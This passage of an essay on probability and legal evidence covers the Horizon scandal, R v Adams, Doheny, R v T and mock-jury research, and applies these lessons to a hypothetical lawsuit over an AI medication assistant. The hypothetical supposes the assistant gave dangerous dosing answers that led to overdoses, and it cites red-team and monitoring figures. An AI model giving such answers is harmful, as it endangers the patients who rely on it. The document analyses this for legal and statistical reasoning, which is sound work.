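The Horizon cases in England show what can happen when courts start from the opposite assumption. Horizon was an accounting system, built by Fujitsu, that the Post Office used in its branches from 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

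A 1984 law required anyone using computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission thought this too burdensome, and Parliament repealed the requirement with effect from 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. A sub-postmaster could challenge the presumption, but the error logs that might have provided such evidence belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

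In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The judge, Peter Fraser, compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

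Even a very reliable system would not have justified the presumption in these cases. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, and that the software invents a shortfall in 1 account in 10,000. A prosecutor could truthfully call the software 99.99% reliable, but it would still create about 14 false shortfalls a year. If ten sub-postmasters a year stole enough to cause a real shortfall, the software would cause most shortfalls. As in Sally Clark's case, the court needs to compare two rare explanations, here theft and software error, and the presumption rules out software error before the trial starts.

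An AI company could benefit from the same presumption. If its log shows a safe answer and the claimant remembers a dangerous one, the court may presume that the log is right unless the claimant can point to a fault. But the company may be the only party that knows whether the software ever drops messages or records them under the wrong account.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested exempting routine material, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, from the change so that trials would not stall over evidence that nobody seriously doubts. An automated grader's scores are clearly not routine. A chatbot transcript is harder to classify, because it looks like an exchange of text messages but software wrote half of it.

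The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had already proposed a more practical test to the ministry. The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults, its error reports and the records of changes to it. If those records were missing or showed serious problems, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. An AI company that keeps version histories and incident reports could meet the disclosure requirement at modest cost. A claimant would then learn about a logged fault before the trial instead of years later.

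## Explaining the figures to a jury: R v Adams

After a judge admits a figure, the jurors have to combine it with the other evidence. At the trial of Denis Adams, the defence tried to teach the jury a formula for doing this.

### One match against all the other evidence

Adams stood trial for rape in January 1995. His DNA matched semen from the attack, and a prosecution expert said the chance of an unrelated innocent man matching was 1 in 200 million. Adams lived in the area, but nothing else linked him to the crime. According to the Open University, the victim had described her attacker as aged 20 to 25, but Adams was 37 and she thought he looked 40 to 42. She did not pick him out at an identity parade and said he did not look like her attacker. His girlfriend testified that he had been with her that night.

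The defence argued that the match probability could be 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million. (Relatives share DNA, so none of these figures applied to Adams's half-brother, a man in his twenties whom nobody tested.) But *Probable cause?* (Balding, 1997) reports that the defence lawyers were more worried that the DNA would overwhelm the evidence in Adams's favour. They called the statistician Peter Donnelly, who recalls in *Appealing statistics* (2007) how he came to explain Bayes' theorem to a judge and jury.

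### Donnelly's calculation

Dawid sets out the method with the defence's lowest figure. About 150,000 men of the right age lived locally, and rounding up to 200,000 allows for an attacker from elsewhere. Before any evidence, Adams is no more likely than the others to be guilty, so the prior odds are 1 to 199,999. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio:

- DNA match: certain if Adams is guilty, 1 in 2 million if he is innocent, so the ratio is 2 million
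- Victim does not identify him: 10% if guilty, 90% if innocent, so 1/9
- Girlfriend gives an alibi: 25% if guilty, 50% if innocent, so 1/2

The DNA raises the odds to about 10 to 1. Multiplying by 1/9 and then by 1/2 lowers them to 10/18, or 5 to 9, which is a probability of guilt of 36%. The dispute over the match probability turns out to matter a great deal:

| Match probability | Odds of guilt after the DNA | After the defence evidence | Probability of guilt |
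|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | 10 to 1 | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| 1 in 20 million | 100 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 200 million | 1,000 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 98% |

Donnelly told the jurors that his percentages for the victim and the alibi were only illustrations and that they should use their own. With a match probability of 1 in 20 million, his percentages give an 85% probability of guilt. Other percentages that are not absurd give quite different results. A juror who thinks that half of all victims would fail to recognise their attacker gets 97%, and one who thinks a guilty man's girlfriend would give the alibi only 5% of the time gets 53%.

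The figures in the table also hold only if the laboratory made no mistake. William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken showed in 2003 how much a small risk of a false match can weaken DNA evidence. If a laboratory wrongly reported a match for 1 innocent man in 100,000, the 98% in the bottom row would fall to under 3%, because the rarity of the profile would hardly matter. In AI testing, a failure reported by an automated grader is likewise weak evidence when the grader's false alarms outnumber the real failures.

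### Two convictions and two appeals

The prosecution did not object to Donnelly's evidence, but the jury still convicted Adams. In April 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they preferred not to use the formula.

The court went further and said the jurors should never have heard about the method. Lord Justice Rose wrote in *Regina v Adams* that jurors evaluate evidence by "their individual common sense and knowledge of the world". He also made the practical objection that jurors who broadly agreed about the alibi might still choose different percentages for it, and that averaging these might give a figure none of them believed. The calculations above show that this difficulty is real, but they also show an advantage of the method. Two jurors who reached 53% and 97% could find out that they disagreed about the girlfriend's and the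 victim's evidence, not the DNA.

Nobody had argued this point before the court, so its remarks did not bind the judge at the retrial. This time the prosecution objected, but the judge let the defence explain Bayes' rule again. He asked the experts from both sides to design something jurors could use, and they wrote a questionnaire. Jurors could estimate, for example, how likely the victim was to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. They could write their answers in boxes and combine them with a formula, using calculators the court provided. The jury convicted Adams again.

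The Court of Appeal dismissed Adams's second appeal in late 1997, and the law reports published the ruling in 1998. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, quote the court's view that such evidence was "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". The court said that experts should not encourage jurors to put numbers on non-scientific evidence unless a case had special features, which this one lacked.

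The two convictions do not show that the jurors misunderstood Bayes' rule. A juror who accepted the prosecution's 1 in 200 million and Donnelly's other figures would have reached a 98% probability of guilt, and might have thought that was enough to convict. Jurors may also have ignored the questionnaire. Nobody knows how they decided, because English law keeps jury deliberations secret.

### Doheny and a different Adams

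In July 1996, between Denis Adams's two appeals, the same court decided *R v Doheny and Adams*. The Adams in that case was Gary Adams, who had no connection with Denis. The court heard his appeal together with Alan Doheny's because both concerned how experts had presented DNA evidence.

The court told experts to explain how the samples match and how rare the matching features are. If they have the data, they may also say roughly how many people in Britain, or in a smaller group, would share those features. They should not estimate how likely it is that the defendant left the stain.

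The judge then explains what the number means. *Regina v Doheny, Adams* gives a model direction for a case in which only four or five men could have left the stain. The judge tells jurors that the defendant is one of those men, and that they must decide on all the evidence whether they are sure he left the stain or whether one of the others may have. This wording avoids both the prosecutor's fallacy and the defence fallacy without mentioning either.

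The court also explained why matching a DNA profile that 26 men in the country share can be strong evidence against a man who was near the scene, but weak evidence against one with a convincing alibi at the other end of England. If 10,000 of the country's 26 million men were nearby, the chance that any of the other 25 matching men was among them is about 1%. This assumes that those men live in random places, which is often untrue of brothers.

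The Open University's *Digital forensics* gives a fuller direction, which it attributes to the Court of Appeal. If the match probability is 1 in 20 million, jurors should hear that Britain's 60 million people probably include two or three others who match, and "certainly no more than 6 or 7". "Certainly" is a little too strong, because there is about a 1% chance that eight or more others match.

A direction like this works less well when a profile is extremely rare. At 1 in 200 million, the expected number of other people in Britain who match is 0.3, so the judge cannot give jurors a number of other matching people to weigh against the defendant. The judge can instead say that, leaving relatives aside, there is about a 1 in 4 chance that anyone else in Britain matches.

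### Shoe marks and R v T

Neither Adams ruling stopped experts from using likelihood ratios for their own scientific evidence. The Court of Appeal considered this practice in *R v T* (2010), a murder case in which shoe marks at the scene resembled those made by the defendant's Nike trainers.

*Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains the expert's method. The sole pattern appeared on 20% of shoes that his laboratory service had examined, which gave a ratio of 5. About half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. He multiplied these by his ratios for size and damage and got roughly 100. He then looked this up on a standard verbal scale and told the jury that the marks gave "a moderate degree of scientific support" to the prosecution's claim. His report did not include the calculation.

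Under cross-examination, he gave sales figures that implied a much higher ratio. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole, 3% of them in the defendant's size, and people in the United Kingdom had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. These figures suggest that only 1 pair in 13,000 had both the pattern and the size. With the same factor of 2 for wear, the ratio would have been about 25,000 instead of 100. Both calculations are crude, since the sales figures cover different periods and the shoes that reach a forensic laboratory may not be typical. But a jury that heard only "moderate support" could not have known how much the ratio depended on the choice of data.

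The court allowed the appeal and criticised the expert's reporting for hiding his reasoning. It also ruled that footwear examiners should not use likelihood ratios, because the data were too poor, and suggested that they say a shoe "could have made" the mark. According to the case summary *T, Regina v*, an examiner who goes further should make clear that the opinion is subjective and avoid calling it "scientific".

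The first criticism was right, but "could have made" is a bad replacement. Redmayne and colleagues point out that the phrase does not rule out any other shoe. They compare the case of Barry George, who was convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando partly because of a particle of gunshot residue in his pocket. The particle could have come from the murder weapon, but it later emerged that finding such a particle was equally likely whether or not he had fired the gun, so it was not evidence that he had. Likewise, an engineer who testifies that an overdose is "consistent with" a dangerous answer from the medication assistant has said nothing about how often people overdose without such an answer.

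In *Evidence evaluation* (2011), forensic scientists objected to the ruling because they feared that courts would take it as a rejection of logical reasoning about evidence. Strictly, the ruling covers only footwear evidence. The judges accepted likelihood ratios for DNA and possibly for other fields with a firm statistical basis. In *Dlugosz* (2013), the same court refused to require statistics before an expert could give an opinion on how significant a DNA finding is.

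Likelihood ratios are now routine for DNA. The Royal Society's *Forensic DNA Analysis*, a primer for courts, calls them the generally accepted method and notes that UK laboratories report no ratio above one billion. Scientists must say which explanations they compared, because the correct ratio for a profile can depend on them. Aitken and Taroni describe a murder in New Zealand in which a witness saw a Maori man running away and the killer left blood. If the defence says the accused was the runner but someone else was the killer, the killer could be anybody, and the expert should use the profile's frequency in the whole population. If the defence says the witness identified the wrong man, the expert should use the frequency among Maori men.

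Even specialists find it hard to put a likelihood ratio into words. The primer defines it correctly, but then gives an example whose denominator is "the probability that the profile has come from another unrelated person". That is the probability of an explanation given the evidence, when it should be the probability of the evidence given the explanation. The prosecutor's fallacy rests on the same confusion, and according to Redmayne and colleagues, *R v T* contains that fallacy too.

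### Finkelstein and Fairley against Tribe

Lawyers were arguing about teaching jurors Bayes' rule long before Denis Adams's trial. In 1970, two years after *Collins*, the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed it in the *Harvard Law Review*. They imagined a man accused of stabbing his girlfriend with a knife that bears a palm print like his, of a kind found in 1 person in 1,000. An expert would show the jurors how much the print should change different starting opinions. A juror who began at 1% should move to 91%, and one who began at 25% to 99.7%. Finkelstein and Fairley thought that jurors without such help would often give the print too little weight.

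Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, replied the next year in "Trial by Mathematics". He argued that the 99.7% was at best the probability that the man's hand left the print. The man might have handled the knife innocently, or someone might have framed him. If an innocent boyfriend had a 10% chance of leaving a print on that knife, the probability of guilt would be about 77%. Tribe also feared that precise numbers would lead jurors to give too little weight to evidence that nobody can measure. He objected to asking jurors to put a number on the defendant's guilt before they had heard all the evidence, or to convict while openly accepting, say, a 5% risk of error. He thought either would damage the presumption of innocence and public respect for verdicts.

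Finkelstein and Fairley answered that jurors already run these risks and that leaving out the numbers only hides them. Dawid's starting probability of 1 in 200,000 that Adams was guilty partly answers Tribe's worry about the presumption of innocence, since it treats the accused like any other man who could have committed the crime. The *Adams* trials also reversed one of Tribe's fears, because the prosecution relied on the impressive number while the defence used Bayes' rule to make sure that the victim's evidence and the alibi still counted.

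Tribe's other objections have lasted better. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, discusses attempts to analyse a whole Dutch murder case with Bayes' rule. He considers this unfeasible because there is no sound way to assign many of the numbers. But he agrees that the approach can stop people from overlooking a third explanation or treating related evidence as independent.

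The Supreme Court of New Jersey took a middle course in *State v. Spann* (1993). A prison guard was accused of fathering an inmate's child, and an expert testified that the probability of paternity was 96.55%. She had started from even odds, like the paternity analysts mentioned earlier, and did not tell the jury. Her likelihood ratio was 28, so a juror who started at 10% should have reached only 76%. The court ordered a new trial and suggested that an expert could show jurors the results for a range of starting points. An expert in the medication case could do this for the overdose without choosing the jurors' starting point.

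### What mock jurors do with the numbers

Thompson and Schumann's 1987 experiment with the robber's hair also tested wording. Half of the 144 students heard that an innocent suspect had a 2% chance of matching, and 16 of those 72 gave answers that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy. The others heard that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Only 3 of them gave such answers, but the defence fallacy became more common. In a second experiment, 73 students read a lawyer's argument for each fallacy. Twenty-one thought the prosecutor's argument was correct, and 50 thought the defence's was. The popularity of the defence's argument suggests that jurors can undervalue statistics as easily as overvalue them.

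People calculate better with whole numbers than with probabilities. Samuel Lindsey, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer gave case files with DNA evidence to 27 legal professionals and 127 law students in Germany. When the files used probabilities, about one professional in ten and almost no students worked out how likely the defendant was to be the source of the DNA. When the files used counts of people instead, about two thirds of the professionals and over 40% of the students did, and guilty verdicts fell from about half to about a third. The gain is usually smaller. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that whole numbers raised correct answers from 4% to 24% on average.

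A lawyer can also exploit the choice of format. Jonathan Koehler found that mock jurors were more convinced by a 0.1% chance that the suspect would match by coincidence than by the statement that 1 in 1,000 people in Houston would match. The second version makes jurors picture the other people who would match, so a fair expert would give both.

People tend to change their opinions too little when they hear a likelihood ratio. Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people a theft case in which the strength of the expert's evidence varied, and their beliefs changed much less than Bayes' rule requires. Many who heard that the evidence gave weak support to the prosecution became less sure of guilt. They probably took "weak" to mean that the prosecution had nothing better. An expert with modest evidence should therefore say which side it supports.

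The type of evidence also matters. In an experiment by William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) with 541 people, verdicts reflected the strength of a DNA match however the expert expressed it, but reflected the strength of a shoe-mark match only when the expert said how often a coincidental match would occur. Participants gave the DNA roughly the weight it should have under a Bayesian model but undervalued the shoe marks. Jurors know that DNA is powerful, but they have no such expectation about shoe marks and probably have none about red-team tests. An expert presenting a red-team result therefore probably needs to say how often a safe system would produce the same result.

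Jurors can also give too much weight to an impressive number when a less impressive one makes it almost irrelevant. Koehler, Chia and Lindsey told mock jurors about a DNA profile shared by 1 person in a billion and a laboratory that made mistakes in 2 cases out of 100. The risk of a false match was therefore about 2%, and the one-in-a-billion figure barely affected it. Yet these jurors convicted more often than jurors who heard only the 2% figure.

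### Mock juries and AI

Experiments on harm from AI have mostly studied blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in cases such as a faked kidnapping call and a harmful weight-loss plan. Each person judged two cases. At first they could blame the AI system, and 36% did. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Where people had blamed the system, they moved some of its share to the victim or the person using the AI in between 27% and 73% of answers, depending on the measure.

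In the medication case, the victim and the user are the same person. Where compensation falls in proportion to the claimant's fault, moving 10 percentage points of blame from the assistant to a claimant with a $1 million loss costs the claimant $100,000. A judge may be able to limit this shift by explaining at the start that only people and companies can be at fault. But the experiment did not test that, because it first gave every participant the chance to blame the system.

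It is unclear from studies of automated cars whether jurors judge machines more harshly than humans. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated system less than a human when both had made driving errors, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more across the situations tested.

Disclosing an AI program's error rates can change verdicts. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* describes a 2025 experiment in which 1,334 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI program had flagged the bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the program had also missed it. The 72.9% figure fell to 48.8% when people were told that half of the program's flags were wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*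 (2025) adds that when the program had missed the bleed, disclosing how often its "all clear" was wrong reduced the share who held the radiologist liable from half to a third.

The drop from 72.9% to 48.8% may partly reflect the defence fallacy. If 1 scan in 100 shows a bleed, a flag that is right half the time raises the probability of a bleed from 1% to 50%, which is a good reason to look again. But jurors may also reasonably sympathise with a doctor who faces many false alarms. A claimant whose conversation with the medication assistant set off the monitor should expect the same reaction and explain how much a flag raises the risk before the company explains how often flags are wrong.

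Mock jurors also seem to reward visible care. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later study in which nearly 300 of them considered a missed brain bleed. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care, but only 53% did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake. An AI company could likewise benefit from a human review that catches nothing, so the claimant's lawyer should ask how many dangerous answers its reviewers found. The corresponding author, Michael Bernstein, says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's view of AI is changing quickly, and these percentages may soon be out of date. None of these studies shows what a real jury would do after weeks of testimony and a long discussion.

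### Agreeing on the numbers before the trial

The experts in Adams's retrial wrote a questionnaire together even though they disagreed about the case. English civil courts can similarly order experts to meet and then write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In the medication case, the experts should be able to agree on the three counts, the written definition of a dangerous answer and the method for calculating the margins of error. The jury could then spend its time on the questions that deserve it, such as whether the test prompts resembled the claimant's conversation.

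Under similar Queensland Courts guidance on DNA evidence, the prosecution should give the defence enough detail to check the calculations, and the court should try to resolve disputes between experts before the trial. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy quote the Law Commission's finding that advocates tend to attack an expert's credibility instead of the basis for the opinion. Early disclosure helps cross-examiners examine that basis, because they can have another expert check the calculation.

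American federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706, and the parties may question that expert and still call their own. Judges seldom do this. In a survey published in 1993, only about one in five had ever done so. The best-known example is the panel of four scientists that Judge Sam Pointer appointed in 1996 for the litigation over silicone breast implants. The panel found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases at issue. A neutral expert can stop jurors from settling on a midpoint between a sound analysis and a bad one. But jurors may trust the court's expert too readily, and in AI cases the judge must find someone who does not depend on the company involved.

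### Directions the jury can take away

Jurors remember more if they have the instructions in writing. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), written directions are now normal in criminal trials, along with "routes to verdict", which list the questions jurors must answer in order. American civil judges can do the same with a special verdict form. Lawyers in the medication case could match each question to the figures that help to answer it:

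| Question for the jury | Most useful figures |
|---|---|
| Did the assistant give the claimant a dangerous answer? | The audit, the monitoring flag, any replays |
| Did that answer cause the overdose? | Overdose rates after dangerous and other answers |
| Did the company know of the danger, or should it have known? | The red-team test, if it came first |
| Would reasonable care have prevented the overdose? | Tests of a corrected version, the cost of the precaution |

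The 500 clean prompts are missing because they help little with the first two questions. They bear on the last two mainly as evidence of how carefully the company tested.

If no transcript survives, the judge could adapt the *Doheny* direction and tell the jury: "If you accept the experts' figures, about 32 users of this assistant overdose each year. About 12 of them had received a dangerous answer and 20 had not. The claimant is one of the 32. You must decide, on all the evidence, whether the claimant was more likely than not one of the 12." Whole numbers of people are easy to picture, but they make the estimate look like a headcount. The figure of 12 is an estimate that depends on the assumption that 1 dangerous answer in 50 leads to an overdose. If the experts dispute that assumption, the judge should give the jurors both sides' numbers.

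### Wording for the three results

An expert's sentence about a test result should include what the testers tested, how often it failed, how uncertain the result is, and what it does not show. For the three results in the medication case:

| Result | Bad sentence | Good sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test | "We tested the assistant 500 times and it is completely safe." | "The assistant gave no dangerous answers to 500 single questions, but a system that fails up to 6 times in 1,000 could easily do the same, and the test did not cover long conversations." |
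| Red-team test | "This assistant endangers six patients out of ten." | "Testers who were trying to make the assistant misbehave got dangerous answers in 120 of 200 conversations; another team might have had much more or less success, and the result does not tell you how often ordinary patients get such answers." |
| Audit | "There is only a 0.03% chance that this patient got a dangerous answer." | "Pharmacists checked 40,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 12 with dangerous answers, which is consistent with a rate of about 1.5 to 5 in 10,000, but that average does not tell you what this patient was told." |

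The good sentences give counts before rates, so jurors can see how much data there is. They also do not describe the true rate as "probably" within the range, because a confidence interval does not give that probability. If a lawyer interrupts after the first few words, the expert should ask to finish the answer.

The monitoring flag needs the most care to explain, because correct and incorrect statements about it sound alike. An expert can say, "A dangerous answer is eight times as likely as a harmless one to set off the monitor." It would be wrong to say, "Because the monitor flagged this answer, it is eight times as likely to be dangerous as harmless." Only about 1 flag in 400 is correct across all the audited conversations.
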